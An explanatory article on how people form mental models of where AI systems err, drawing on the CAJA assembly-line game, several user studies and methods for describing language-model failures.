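# Users' mental models of where an AI fails, and what model updates do to them

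## What is a mental model of an AI's errors?

People who work with an AI system form beliefs about what it does well and where it goes wrong. A programmer may come to trust a coding assistant with routine tests but not with time zones. Researchers in human-computer interaction call such a set of beliefs a mental model. It may be vague or partly mistaken, but it guides people's decisions about whether to use each answer the system produces.

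Doctors, judges and loan officers now make some of their decisions with advice from AI. The quality of those decisions depends partly on the AI's accuracy and partly on whether the person knows when to follow it. When developers replace the AI with a newer version, the person's beliefs about when to follow it may no longer be correct.

### The decision cycle

Much of the vocabulary comes from a group at the University of Washington, Microsoft Research and the University of Michigan. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond Accuracy*, studied AI-advised decision making, an arrangement in which an AI recommends an action and a person makes the final decision. Their running example is a doctor who must decide whether to place a patient in a special outpatient program after a hospital stay. The program is expensive, but it should lower the chance that the patient has to come back. A classifier,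 meaning a piece of software that sorts cases into categories, predicts which patients will return within 30 days. Doctor and classifier go through the same four steps for every patient:

1. The environment provides an input, *x*. Here that is a patient who is about to go home, with an age, a blood pressure and a medical history.
2. The AI suggests an action, *h*(*x*), which is to enroll the patient or not.
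3. The doctor makes a decision, *u*. She either accepts the recommendation or overrides it and decides by other means.
4. The environment returns a reward, *r*. It depends on what she did, on what the best action would have been (which she could not see at the time) and on other costs, such as her time.

Team performance is the total reward over many rounds. In the fourth step, the doctor also learns from the outcomes which recommendations she can rely on.

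This simplified picture leaves out the common case in which a recommendation shifts the doctor's opinion a little without settling it. It also assumes that the doctor gets feedback and can easily interpret it. In a real hospital, the outcome takes weeks to appear, and if an enrolled patient stays well, the doctor cannot tell whether the prediction was wrong or the program worked.

### The error boundary and the user's version of it

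A classifier's error boundary is the function *f*: (*x*, *h*(*x*)) → {true, false}, which is true when the recommended action *h*(*x*) is correct for patient *x* and false when it is wrong. For example, a classifier might be wrong for young patients with low blood pressure and right for everyone else.

The error boundary differs from the decision boundary, a more familiar term in machine learning. The decision boundary separates the patients for whom the classifier predicts a return to hospital from those for whom it does not. Anyone with a copy of the software can trace it by feeding in cases. Finding the error boundary also requires the correct answers, so even the developer knows it only for cases with known outcomes. The error boundary can move without any change to the software if the hospital begins to treat a different sort of patient.

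A mental model here is the user's own version of the error boundary. Bansal and colleagues write it as *m*: *x*′ → {true, false}, a function from each input to whether the user trusts the AI to get it right. The *x*′ stands for the input as described by the features the user can see, which may differ from the features the classifier uses. The doctor may know that a patient skips medication, which the electronic record omits. The classifier may have recent test results that she has not looked at. Two patients who look alike to her can therefore be different inputs to the classifier, and an error on one of them will seem random to her. How random errors look (their stochasticity) and how simply a person could describe them (their parsimony) both affect what users can learn.

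The true-or-false version of *m* is the simplest. A richer mental model would assign a probability to each kind of patient, and could depend on the AI's recommendation as well as the patient's features.

Where the user's version departs from the real boundary, two kinds of mistake follow.

| | The AI is right | The AI is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **The doctor accepts** | Good decision | Overreliance |
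| **The doctor overrides** | Underreliance | Good decision, at the cost of deciding by other means |

Suppose the classifier errs on young patients with low blood pressure. A doctor can learn part of this pattern from experience and still make bad decisions. If she concludes that the classifier errs on all young patients, she has drawn the boundary too wide and will override good advice about those without low blood pressure. If she has noticed the problem only in young men, she has drawn it too narrow and will accept bad advice about young women.

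### When the mental model matters

Overriding the AI takes time and effort, because someone then has to do the work. If it took none, the doctor could examine every case herself and would not need to know where the classifier fails.

In a hypothetical example, a classifier is wrong about 50 of 1,000 patients, making it 95% accurate. Forty of the errors fall in a group of 100 patients whom the doctor can recognize, and the other ten are scattered among the remaining 900. A wrong decision costs $1,000. A full review of a case costs $100 and always yields the right answer. If the doctor accepts every recommendation, the errors cost $50,000. If she reviews every case, the reviews cost $100,000. If she knows about the group and reviews only those 100 patients, she spends $10,000 on reviews and loses $10,000 to the scattered errors, for a total of $20,000.

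A review is worthwhile when the chance of an error, multiplied by the cost of a wrong decision, exceeds the cost of the review. In the group, the chance of an error is 40%, so a review is worth up to $400. Among the others, it is about 1.1%, so a review is worth up to about $11. The doctor should review everybody if a review costs less than $11 and nobody if it costs more than $400. Knowing the group saves her money only when the cost is between those two amounts.

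Many everyday uses of AI fall below the lower limit. A person who asks for an anagram can check the letters in seconds, whatever they believe about the system's spelling. Medical diagnosis is different, and the doctor's review is fallible too. A doctor who overrides the classifier relies on her own judgment, so she needs some idea of where the classifier does badly and where she does better than it.

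### Knowing when a system errs and knowing how it works

The idea of a mental model is much older than its use for AI errors. Andrews, Lilly and colleagues (2022), in *The role of shared mental models in human-AI teams*, trace it to the psychologist Kenneth Craik, who wrote in 1943 of "small-scale models" of reality, and to Philip Johnson-Laird, who developed it into a theory in the early 1980s. The cognitive scientist Donald Norman applied it to everyday machines. In a chapter of *Mental Models*, Norman (1983) describes watching people think aloud while they solved arithmetic problems on pocket calculators. They cleared the calculators when they didn't need to, and pressed the key several times to be safe. Some of them called this a superstition, but Norman thought it sensible, because one rule that worked on every calculator spared them from remembering how calculators differed. He concluded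 that mental models are incomplete and unstable, and that they need to be workable more than accurate. His example also fits the arithmetic above, since an extra key press took almost no effort and users had little reason to learn exactly when they needed it.

Early work on AI asked whether users understand how a system works. Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2012), in *Tell Me More?*, gave 62 people a music recommender to use for five days. Everyone had a 15-minute introduction to the controls, and about half had another 15 minutes on how the program worked, such as how it judged two artists to be similar. The introduction was meant to teach only a functional model, which covers how to use a system, while the extra lesson was meant to teach a structural model, which covers how and why it works. Participants then answered six multiple-choice questions about which action would best produce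 a given result. They rated their confidence in each answer from 1 to 4, and that rating was added to their score if they were right and subtracted if they were wrong. The group with the extra lesson scored significantly higher on both the first and last days. Neither group's average changed significantly in between, so five days of use did not make up for the missing lesson.

None of those questions was about where the recommender would fail, and with music only the listener can judge what counts as a failure. A good mental model includes a system's "limits and boundary conditions", according to *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), a review of research on how AI systems explain themselves. But a user can know how a system works without knowing its limits. A doctor may understand that a classifier weighs age, test results and earlier admissions, but not know that it goes wrong on young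 patients with low blood pressure. Or she may have learned that pattern from experience without knowing its cause. Bansal and colleagues therefore separated the question "How does the system work?" from "When does the system err?" and studied only the second. They point out that some explanations of how an AI works do not tell the user when it will fail and need a person to step in.

General trust is an attitude toward the system as a whole, whereas a mental model of its errors is a belief about which inputs it gets wrong. Two doctors may each accept the classifier's advice on nineteen patients in twenty and disagree completely about for which patients to reject it. The literature does not always distinguish the two terms. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019), for example, uses "trust" for the belief about individual inputs.

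The mental model is also different from the confidence that many AI systems report, such as a 90% probability that a patient will return. The AI produces that figure, and it can be high when the answer is wrong. The doctor can treat it as one more visible feature and learn, for instance, that high figures mean little for a certain kind of patient. The figure would help her more in judging when to trust the AI if it were well calibrated, meaning that predictions with a stated confidence of 90% came true nine times in ten. She would still have to interpret it correctly, and studies that *Beyond Accuracy* cites found that people have trouble understanding probabilities and even plain accuracy figures.

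### How researchers measure mental models

Nobody can observe a mental model directly. Norman distinguished the system, the designer's account of the system, the user's mental model of it, and the scientist's account of that mental model. A published study contains only the scientist's account, which depends heavily on the study's method.

Methods for studying people's mental models of AI vary a great deal. Sanchez, Vereschak and Deroy (2026), in *Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction*, reviewed 88 empirical studies. Some evaluated how well people understood one particular system, while others collected lay theories about a whole class of systems. Some assumed that people reason about an AI by analogy with other things or as if it were a person, which the older division into functional and structural models does not cover. The choice of method depended more on the type of system and the habits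 of each research community than on theory. The review offers nine guidelines for choosing more deliberately. Until researchers follow such guidelines, two papers on "mental models" may have measured quite different things, and a finding about what people think of chatbots in general tells us little about whether a doctor knows where her classifier fails.

*[MM/AI] Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction*, a 2026 proposal by Sanchez, Yun and colleagues for a 2027 workshop, sorts methods for studying mental models into four groups: interviews and open questions; thinking aloud or teaching the system to someone else; structured judgments such as comprehension scales and prediction tests; and drawing or card sorting. The practical options for studying beliefs about errors are to ask people what they believe, test their predictions, or watch what they do.

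Asking people about their beliefs is the most direct method, and it can bring out beliefs the researcher did not expect. But it relies on introspection, which Andrews and colleagues describe as not fully reliable. They add that a question can change the belief it is meant to measure. For example, asking people how trustworthy an AI is may make them more skeptical of it. People are also poor judges of how much they know. In the music study, participants without the extra lesson rated their understanding at 4.5 out of 7 on the first day and 5.25 on the last, although their test scores had not significantly improved.

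A prediction test shows the user a new input and asks whether the AI will get it right. This comes closest to the definition, because the researcher can compare the user's answers with the AI's real error boundary and count separately how often the user wrongly expected success or failure. The test's weakness is that people may predict carefully when asked, but accept the AI's advice out of habit when they make actual decisions.

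Behavior under real stakes avoids that problem. Bansal and colleagues had online workers play a game in which a simulated AI gave advice about objects on an assembly line, and they inferred the players' beliefs from which advice each one accepted or overrode. *Understanding Mental Models of AI through Player-AI Interaction* (2021) describes this as using performance to indicate how accurate a mental model is, and argues that records of play can reveal mental models alongside what people consciously report. But workload, stress and fatigue also affect what people do, as Andrews and colleagues warn, which makes it harder to infer beliefs from behavior. The stakes affect behavior too. The doctor in the invented example is right to review a patient in the group of 100 even though the classifier has a 60% chance of being correct about that patient, so an observer who took her override to mean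 "she thinks it is wrong" would misread her.

Research of this kind has grown steadily since 2018, according to the workshop organizers, but much of it is not about errors. *Exploring users' mental models of conversational agents* (Cena and Grasso, 2025) reviews work on chatbots and voice assistants, where a gap between what users expect and what they get often leads to frustration. *Navigating AI Errors* (July 2026), a human factors paper, noted that there was still little research comparing different patterns of AI error.

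The definitions also fit newer systems less well. An error boundary assumes that each output is either right or wrong, which suits a readmission classifier better than an AI agent that spends an hour editing a program and gets most of it right. Sanchez and colleagues observe that such agents are opaque and adaptive, and that they act for the user across files, applications and the web. In their example, a programmer believes that a coding agent cannot read the files named in .gitignore, a list of files that version-control software leaves out. If the belief is false, the programmer may unknowingly send sensitive data to an outside company. Asking programmers only whether the agent's code would be correct would not reveal this belief.

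## Does knowing where an AI fails improve the team's results?

In the hypothetical hospital, the doctor saved money by knowing which patients her classifier got wrong. This benefit is hard to test with real doctors because their results also depend on their medical skill. Bansal and colleagues avoided the problem with a game in which players have no skill at the task and can do well only by learning when the AI is wrong.

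### The CAJA game

In the game, which runs on an open-source platform called CAJA, the player decides whether objects of various shapes, sizes and colors on an assembly line are defective. An AI called Marvin recommends an answer for each object and is right 80% of the time. The player can accept the recommendation or press a "compute" button, which always produces the right answer. Accepting a right recommendation earns 4 cents, accepting a wrong one loses 16 cents, and computing earns nothing. The player sees the result before moving on to the next object.

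The software randomly generates the rule for what counts as defective, so the player's knowledge of the world doesn't help. But Marvin's errors follow a pattern that the player can learn. For instance, he might be wrong about every small circle and right about everything else.

Suppose a player sees 100 objects: 20 small circles (10 red and 10 blue), 20 small squares and 60 large objects. Marvin is wrong about all the small circles and nothing else. The player's earnings depend on what she believes about Marvin's errors.

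| What the player believes | What she does | Earnings in cents |
|---|---|---|
| Marvin is always right | Accepts everything | 80 × 4 − 20 × 16 = 0 |
| Marvin is never reliable | Computes everything | 0 |
| Marvin errs on small circles (correct) | Computes the 20 small circles | 80 × 4 = 320 |
| Marvin errs on small red circles (too narrow) | Computes 10 small circles and accepts the other 10 | 80 × 4 − 10 × 16 = 160 |
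| Marvin errs on all small objects (too wide) | Computes the 20 small circles and 20 small squares | 60 × 4 = 240 |

The last two players are both half right, but the cautious one earns more because accepting an error costs 16 cents, while overriding a good answer costs only the 4 cents that accepting it would have earned.

The payoffs also determine how reliable Marvin must be for accepting his answers to make sense. If he is right about a kind of object with probability *p*, accepting his answer earns an average of 4*p* − 16(1 − *p*) cents, or 20*p* − 16, which is positive only when *p* is greater than 0.8. If Marvin is right about 70% of large squares, a player who accepts his advice on them loses an average of 2 cents each time.

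Marvin's overall accuracy is exactly at this threshold, so a player who accepts every recommendation earns nothing, and so does one who refuses every recommendation. The whole 320 cents comes from telling one kind of object from another. The same knowledge would be worth much less with a smaller penalty or a more accurate AI. If a wrong answer cost 4 cents instead of 16, a player who accepted everything would earn 240 cents, and perfect knowledge would add only 80. If the penalty stayed at 16 cents but Marvin were right 95% of the time, accepting everything would earn 300 cents, and perfect knowledge would again add 80. With the game's payoffs, a perfect mental model is worth most when the AI is exactly 80% accurate. The game is therefore a good test of whether mental models matter, but it exaggerates how much they would matter with a more accurate AI or smaller penalties.

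### Do people with better mental models do better?

The players were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Bansal and colleagues hired 25 for each version of the game and paid them an average of $20 an hour. Over the rounds, the average player's earnings moved closer to those of an ideal player who knew Marvin's errors from the start.

One player's record shows the link between beliefs and earnings. The AI, Marvin, was wrong about small circles. After losing money on a small red circle, she learned to override Marvin on those, but then lost money on small blue ones. She learned to override it on those too, made one more mistake on a red one, and then stopped making mistakes on small circles of any color. She made far more wrong decisions before round 45 than after.

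The averages probably overstate how well the players did. To remove people who were clicking at random, the researchers dropped the lowest-scoring quarter of players, which left about 19 in each version. Some of those dropped may have tried hard but never worked out the pattern.

*A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* compared players by the quality of their mental models, sorting their accounts of when Marvin erred into correct, partially correct, unsure and wrong. Players with a correct account scored higher than those with a wrong one.

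This comparison shows a correlation. Players weren't assigned good or bad mental models, and an attentive player would probably both earn more and describe Marvin better. But the rules of the game leave few other explanations for a high score. Expertise can't help, and no fixed habit of accepting or computing earns anything on average. A player who makes a steady profit must be treating the objects Marvin gets wrong differently from the others, even if she can't describe the pattern. Experiments in the same game also suggest the link is causal. Players earned more when Marvin's errors followed a simpler pattern, even though its accuracy was the same. An update that changed which objects Marvin got wrong could reduce players' earnings even though it made Marvin more accurate.

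In most real tasks, people bring skills of their own, so cause and effect are harder to separate. In *Mental Models of AI Agents in a Cooperative Game Setting*, Gero, Ashktorab and colleagues (2021) studied Passcode, a word game in which one player thinks of a word and gives one-word hints while the other guesses. An AI called WordBot gave the hints, and 11% of its hints about food were bad, compared with 35% of its hints about places. Its hints for "paris" were "city", "usa" and "plant".

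In the main study, 89 Mechanical Turk workers played five or ten rounds, with up to five guesses a round, and then answered questions about how WordBot worked. The researchers divided them at the median number of wins. The losers gave higher average ratings than the winners to the statements that WordBot adjusted its hints after a wrong guess (4.6 against 3.9), remembered earlier rounds (4.4 against 3.6), and gave many antonyms (4.6 against 3.5). All three differences were statistically significant. In fact, WordBot rarely adjusted its hints and had no memory of earlier rounds, and only 11% of its hints were antonyms.

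But these three questions were about how WordBot played. The survey questions closest to an error boundary were about its knowledge of pop culture, places and food, and winners and losers did not differ significantly on those. The losers also gave higher average ratings on all seven questions. They may have had specific false beliefs about WordBot, or just been more willing to agree with any statement about what it could do.

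Losing could also have caused some of the false beliefs. When Gero and colleagues earlier asked 11 people to think aloud as they played, some took a baffling hint as a sign of their own stupidity. A player who thinks that way may overestimate WordBot after repeated losses.

### What happens when people learn about the errors

A stronger test is to teach people where an AI fails and see whether their results improve. *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models*, by Druce, Niehaus and colleagues (2021), describes such a study from an explainable AI program run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. Participants played a small custom version of StarCraft II, a video game about commanding armies. They used two groups of five marines to defend a base against waves of three enemies, and could command both groups themselves or hand one over to an AI. Participants earned 20 points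 for each surviving marine and another 100 for an undamaged supply depot.

The researchers built flaws into the AI that made it do badly in about a third of the waves. In one version, the AI stopped attacking and just walked toward the enemies whenever an enemy was in the bottom left quarter of the map and the player had an odd number of marines.

Participants played alone, then with the AI, and then with the AI again after studying explanations of its behavior. The explanations came with replays and named the features of the situation that had led to each action, such as the number of enemies in one half of the map. Participants read the explanations aloud and said what they thought each one meant. Their mental models and scores improved after the explanations, and the researchers found no significant improvement in either without explanations. Charles River Analytics, the company that developed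 the explanations, reports that participants followed the AI where it performed well but not where it performed badly.

Some players also used their knowledge in a way that the CAJA game does not allow. Once they understood a flaw, they moved their own marines to draw enemies out of the bottom left of the map, so the AI never faced the situation in which it failed. A person who knows where an AI fails can sometimes change its inputs, which may be better than waiting for a bad answer and overriding it.

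Giving people this knowledge took a lot of effort. The participants had each played StarCraft II for 50 to 100 hours and expected the AI to behave like the ones in commercial games. After a few failures, some called it "terrible" and did not want to use it. Others rejected correct explanations because no human would fail that way.

The cause of the improvement is also somewhat uncertain. The explanations, which included a tutorial led by an experimenter, came last, after participants had already practiced. The paper does not describe a comparison group that practiced for the same amount of time without explanations. It also omits the number of participants and leaves the full findings to a separate publication.

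Narayanan and Feigh (2025) did use comparison groups in *Impact of Team Models in Hierarchical Human-Agent Decision-Making Teams*, and their results were less encouraging. They recruited 80 people online to manage disaster relief in a storm-struck city. In each of 12 tasks, the participant had to place food and a generator on a map. One AI agent suggested where to put the food, and another suggested where to put the generator. Each agent also supplied a summary map of flooding and no-go areas, and each was right half the time.

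The experiment had four groups of 20. For two of the groups, the agents' summary maps sometimes conflicted because one or the other was wrong. For the other two, the maps always matched, but both were wrong in six of the 12 tasks. Only one group in each pair read instructions about the inconsistency between the agents and its effect on the maps.

When the maps matched, the instructions made no significant difference to people's scores. Narayanan and Feigh attribute this to participants having no correct map to use when both agents were wrong. Knowing that an answer is probably wrong doesn't help people much if they can't find a better one. In the CAJA game, players can always get a better one by pressing the compute button, which costs them only the 4 cents a good recommendation would have earned.

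When the maps conflicted, the participants *without* the instructions scored significantly higher on average. They checked more of the information and took longer to decide, probably because the conflict had put them on guard. Narayanan and Feigh suggest that the instructions gave the other group an "illusion of understanding", which made them less careful at first. That group did improve over the 12 tasks, by an average of 1.03 points a task on a 100-point scale. The group without instructions improved by 0.57 points a task, which was not statistically significant. But each figure has a margin of 0.4, so the experiment does not show that one group learned faster than the other. Narayanan and Feigh call for longer trials.

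People who had read the instructions decided faster and, when the agents conflicted, reported less effort and mental demand. They also agreed with the agents more often, but were no better at agreeing only when the agents were right. The scores did not include time or effort, so the instructions might still be worthwhile in a job where saving time and effort matters more than a small loss of accuracy.

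The instructions described how the agents came to disagree but did not identify the tasks each would get wrong, so they were less specific than a rule such as "Marvin errs on small circles". *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023) tested more specific information by telling people about the kinds of input on which an AI did badly. Its three experiments found benefits, but not in every case.

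### Can knowing how a system works make things worse?

People might also avoid an AI's errors by understanding how it works. Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues tested this in *From Use to Oversight* (2026) with a writing assistant that suggested ways to continue a sentence. They asked 48 people, most of them infrequent users of such tools, to write a cover letter for a customer service job. Half first watched a four-minute video on how to use the assistant, while the other half watched a nine-minute video that also explained how it produced its suggestions. The assistant offered up to five suggestions at a time, and the researchers made two in every five contain a grammar or spelling mistake.

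The researchers expected the longer video to help people write better letters. Those who watched it understood the assistant better, averaging 6.1 out of 7 on a short test, compared with 5.2 for the others. But the grammar checker Grammarly counted significantly more errors per word in their letters, a moderately large difference of 0.67 standard deviations. Two researchers also rated the letters for relevance, flow and tone, and found no significant differences.

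One plausible reason, according to Rismani and colleagues, is that people who understood the assistant trusted it too much. Of the suggestions they accepted, 22.6% contained a planted mistake, compared with 14.6% in the other group. That difference could have been chance (*p* = .084), but their letters also contained more flawed suggestions per word, and that difference was statistically significant. Both groups were paying some attention, since choosing at random would have given a rate of about 40%. In the interviews, most people in both groups said they had noticed the mistakes.

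There are other reasons for caution. Only 42% of the people who watched the longer video were native English speakers, compared with 67% of the others. When the researchers took native language into account, the difference in flawed suggestions per word was no longer significant (*p* = .073). A pilot study with eight people also found a difference in the opposite direction. In the pilot, 11% of the suggestions accepted by people with the fuller explanation were flawed, compared with 22% for the rest. The pilot was too small to settle the question, but the main study was also fairly small, with 48 people.

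Even if the result holds up, it does not show that knowing where an AI fails is harmful. The longer video explained how the assistant generated and filtered its suggestions, but this could not help anyone predict which suggestions would contain a mistake, because the researchers' software had chosen those suggestions at random. People could find the mistakes only by reading each suggestion carefully. Rismani and colleagues conclude that designers should put less effort into explaining how such an assistant works and more into features that show the quality of its suggestions and prompt people to think before accepting them.

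## Which patterns of error can people learn?

The writing assistant's mistakes followed no pattern that people could learn, but a player who knew the rule about small circles could predict all of Marvin's errors. Most real systems probably fall between these extremes.

### Parsimony, stochasticity and dimensionality

Bansal and colleagues describe an error boundary as parsimonious if it has a short description. To measure its length, they write the errors as a logical formula. The smallest part of the formula is a literal, which pairs a feature with a value, such as "age = young". Joining literals with "and" (∧) makes a conjunction, and a formula can join several conjunctions with "or" (∨). A classifier that errs on young patients with low blood pressure has a formula with one conjunction of two literals:

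(age = young ∧ blood pressure = low)

If it also errs on old patients with high blood pressure, the formula needs a second conjunction and is less parsimonious:

(age = young ∧ blood pressure = low) ∨ (age = old ∧ blood pressure = high)

Real errors may not follow a formula like this. Bansal and colleagues chose this kind of formula because they could vary its complexity and measure how well people learned it.

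Stochasticity describes how cleanly the formula separates errors from successes. Two probabilities define it: the chance of an error on an input that matches the formula, and the chance of an error on one that doesn't. If the classifier errs on every young patient with low blood pressure and on nobody else, the probabilities are 1 and 0, and the boundary is not stochastic. If it gets 10% of that group right, the first probability falls to 0.9, and a doctor who knows the formula will sometimes override good advice. In the hypothetical hospital, the probabilities were 0.4 for the group of patients the doctor could recognize and about 0.01 for everyone else.

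Errors can look random for several reasons. Developers often prefer a simple classifier that gets a few borderline cases wrong to a complicated one that fits every case in the training data, because the simple one tends to do better on new patients. A doctor may see little in common among those borderline cases. The user also can't see some of the features that matter. Outcomes also depend partly on chance. Two patients with identical records may go home on the same day, and one may trip on the stairs and return to the hospital.

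Bansal and colleagues also consider the task's dimensionality, which is the number of features that describe each input. An object described by its shape, color and size has three. More features mean more patterns for the user to rule out. If each feature has two possible values, three features allow 12 conjunctions of two literals, while six allow 60. A user looking for a pair of such conjunctions faces 66 pairs with three features and 1,770 with six. Giving the AI more features may make it more accurate, but its errors may become harder to learn if users have to think about those features too.

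### What players of the game learned

Bansal and colleagues tested all three properties in the assembly-line game. To test parsimony, they compared formulas with one conjunction, such as "red and square", with formulas that had two, such as "red and square, or small and circle". Some features are more eye-catching than others, so they gave different players equivalent formulas, and one player's Marvin might fail on red squares while another's failed on blue circles. Players earned more with one conjunction than with two over the last 50 of 100 rounds, when they had had time to learn, as graphs in *Three Maxims for Developing Human-Centered AI for Decision Making* (Bansal, 2021) show.

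Players also generally earned less as the number of visible features rose from three to six. But with the number of features held constant, they did better when a single conjunction had more literals, which is the opposite of what the definition of parsimony suggests. Bansal and colleagues explain that the added literals made the errors more specific.

That might help because a longer formula matches fewer kinds of object. Six features with two values each make 64 kinds. A formula with two literals matches 16 of them, and a formula with six literals matches only one. If Marvin makes 20 errors in 100 rounds, a player facing the two-literal formula sees each failing kind about once and has to work out what the kinds have in common, while a player facing the six-literal formula sees the same kind fail 20 times and can memorize it. The number of failing kinds may therefore matter more than the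 length of the formula. This would also fit the other results, because adding a conjunction or a visible feature usually increases the number of failing kinds.

To study stochasticity, Bansal and colleagues compared four versions of the game. In three, Marvin never erred on objects that didn't match the formula, and erred on those that did with probability 1, 0.85 or 0.7. They call the error boundary one-sided when the probability was 0.85 or 0.7. In the fourth, the boundary was two-sided, because Marvin erred on 85% of the objects that matched the formula and 15% of those that didn't.

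Players learned the patterns when all the errors fell inside the formula. The share of players making the best choice rose over the rounds to 100%, although learning was harder when Marvin was sometimes right about objects inside the formula. In the two-sided version, the share stayed close to 50%.

A two-sided pattern should be harder to learn, because some errors are misleading. Suppose 20 of every 100 objects match the formula. In the two-sided version, Marvin makes an average of 17 errors on those 20 objects and 12 on the other 80. A player looking for what the errors have in common must discount the 12. In the one-sided versions, every error fits the pattern.

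### How strong is the evidence?

The two-sided version also gave players much less reason to learn. Players earned 4 cents for accepting a right answer and lost 16 for accepting a wrong one. The table shows what these payoffs imply for each version, again assuming that 20 of every 100 objects match the formula.

| Chance of error inside the formula | Chance of error outside it | Average result of accepting inside | Average result of accepting outside | Best average earnings over 100 objects |
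|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −16 cents | 4 cents | 320 cents |
| 0.85 | 0 | −13 cents | 4 cents | 320 cents |
| 0.7 | 0 | −10 cents | 4 cents | 320 cents |
| 0.85 | 0.15 | −13 cents | 1 cent | 80 cents |

In the two-sided version, a player who knows the formula perfectly earns only about 80 cents more than one who ignores Marvin and computes everything. Even that advantage is hard to notice. A player who accepts Marvin's answer on 20 objects outside the formula should earn 20 cents on average, but has about a 35% chance of only breaking even or losing money. Giving up on Marvin would be understandable, and the experiment provides no way to distinguish it from a failure to learn.

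Falling earnings have the same problem as a measure of how much worse people's mental models were. Bansal reports that teams earned less as Marvin's errors became more stochastic, with a much larger drop when the errors were two-sided, but a perfect player would also have earned less. A fairer test would pay about 7.5 cents for accepting a right answer in the two-sided version, so that accepting an answer outside the formula would be worth about 4 cents on average, as it is in the other versions.

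Changing the error probabilities can also change Marvin's overall accuracy. With 20 matching objects in every 100, Marvin would be right 80% of the time in the first version, 83% in the second, 86% in the third and 71% in the fourth. To keep the fourth, two-sided version at 80%, only about 7 objects in every 100 could match the formula, which would give players fewer chances to learn it. Either way, the versions would differ in more than stochasticity.

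Bansal and colleagues report that when Marvin erred on 70% of the objects inside the formula, fewer than half the players trusted it in some of the rounds when it was right. They offer this as another sign that randomness made learning harder. But if those rounds involved objects inside the formula, the players had good reason to be suspicious, because accepting Marvin's advice on such objects would have lost them an average of 10 cents each time.

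The samples were also small, and the researchers removed the lowest-scoring quarter of players. This matters most for the finding that everyone eventually learned the one-sided patterns, because the excluded players were the most likely to have failed. The true share could be closer to three-quarters of those who took part. The researchers report no statistical tests of the differences between versions.

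The results for conjunctions and features are more convincing than the result for two-sided errors, because changing the conjunctions or features doesn't reduce what a perfect player could earn if Marvin's accuracy stays the same. But each version had about 19 players left, so the experiments show the likely direction of these effects better than their size.

### Simple for whom?

The formulas in the game used only features that players could see. Outside the game, a simple error pattern can look random to someone who doesn't see the feature it depends on. Suppose a classifier errs exactly when a patient's potassium level is high. Its formula has one literal and no randomness, but the doctor hasn't looked at the potassium results. If 30% of her young patients and 10% of her old ones have high potassium, she sees a classifier that is wrong about 30% of the young and 10% of the old. To her,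 the errors are two-sided, like the ones that players hardly learned.

Showing her the test result would make the pattern learnable, but would also give her another feature to track. Bansal and colleagues recommend removing features that neither the AI nor the person needs. For the rest, they suggest weighing how much each feature adds to the AI's accuracy against how much it harms the user's mental model. But hiding a feature that explains the errors, as in the potassium example, could harm the mental model too.

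Counting literals can also overstate how hard a pattern is to learn. *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms That Are Available, Compact, and Aligned* (2026) argues that people can predict a complex system if they can grasp its behavior as a single idea. For example, people expect a vending machine to deliver the item they paid for, even if they don't know how the machine works. What counts as a single idea depends on the person: a rule that allows whatever is legal under US hate speech law may be a single idea for a First Amendment expert but not for most other people.

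People can easily remember an error pattern with a long formula if they already know the concept it describes. For example, doctors say that a patient has metabolic syndrome if at least three of five conditions are present, including high blood pressure and a large waist. Written as a formula, "the AI errs on patients with metabolic syndrome" needs ten conjunctions of three conditions each. A doctor who knows the syndrome could easily remember this pattern, and could apply it if she had the patient's measurements.

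### When a simple rule is less exact

Parsimony and low stochasticity can conflict. For example, a classifier might be wrong about young patients with low blood pressure unless they take a certain drug, which 15 in every 100 of them do. A doctor could remember the short rule, "young with low blood pressure", and accept that it will be wrong about those 15, or remember the exact rule, which has an extra literal for the drug.

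The short rule can be the better choice if she is likely to misremember the exact one. With the game's payoffs, the short rule costs her 60 cents per 100 such patients, because she passes up 15 good recommendations worth 4 cents each. The exact rule avoids that loss, but if she misremembers it and wrongly accepts the classifier's advice on four patients who don't take the drug, she loses 64 cents.

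Developers face a similar choice when they decide which model to release. Bansal and colleagues point out that a model with a simpler error boundary may also have a more stochastic one. If two models are about equally accurate, they recommend the one whose errors are less stochastic. They would accept slightly lower accuracy if people's better decisions more than made up for it. They also suggest giving users a scratchpad that records and summarizes the errors seen so far, which might help people cope with a more complex pattern, but they did not test it. They say that training methods still need work before they can reliably produce simple, predictable errors.

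### Do real models have simple error boundaries?

The researchers built Marvin's error pattern into the game. With a real model, someone has to discover whether the errors follow a formula at all. Bansal and colleagues point to a 2018 project by Besmira Nushi, Ece Kamar and Eric Horvitz that used decision trees to predict and display a model's errors. A decision tree sorts inputs by a series of tests on their features. Each path through the tree is a conjunction, such as "young and low blood pressure", so the method produces descriptions much like the game's formulas. It was meant to help developers debug models, and Bansal and colleagues say it needs more testing as an aid to people making decisions.

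Finding the right features is harder for language models, because a question typed into a chatbot has no ready-made features like the age column in a patient's record. *ProbeLLM* (2026) describes a system that searches for patterns in a model's errors. It adds a description of the error to each question the model got wrong, then groups similar cases. Another language model writes a short description of each group. To find where the failures stop, the system also compares some failures with the most similar questions that the model got right.

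*TRUE* (2026) groups similar problems and compares the model's incorrect reasoning with reference solutions to find the steps where they diverge. It then estimates how much each recurring weakness affects the results.

Both methods suggest that at least some errors fall into groups that people can describe. But both form those descriptions using the correct answers, which users don't have when they decide whether to trust the model. "Drops a minus sign halfway through" may describe an error accurately, but a user can't predict from it which questions will cause the error. She needs a description that she can match to the question, or at least to the model's answer.

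The description also has to separate cases where the model fails more often from cases where it fails less often. Suppose a model makes 50 errors on 1,000 questions, and 30 of those errors are on questions that contain numbers. If 600 of the 1,000 questions contain numbers, the error rate is 5% with or without them, so knowing that most errors involve numbers doesn't help a user predict which questions the model will get wrong.

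Lists of known weaknesses can mislead for a similar reason. The survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026) distinguishes fundamental failures, which affect many kinds of task, from limitations in particular areas where people expect a model to be competent. It notes that research typically begins with simple, intuitive tests that expose glaring failures. Such tests can show that a weakness exists, but not necessarily how often it causes failures in ordinary use or how far it extends.

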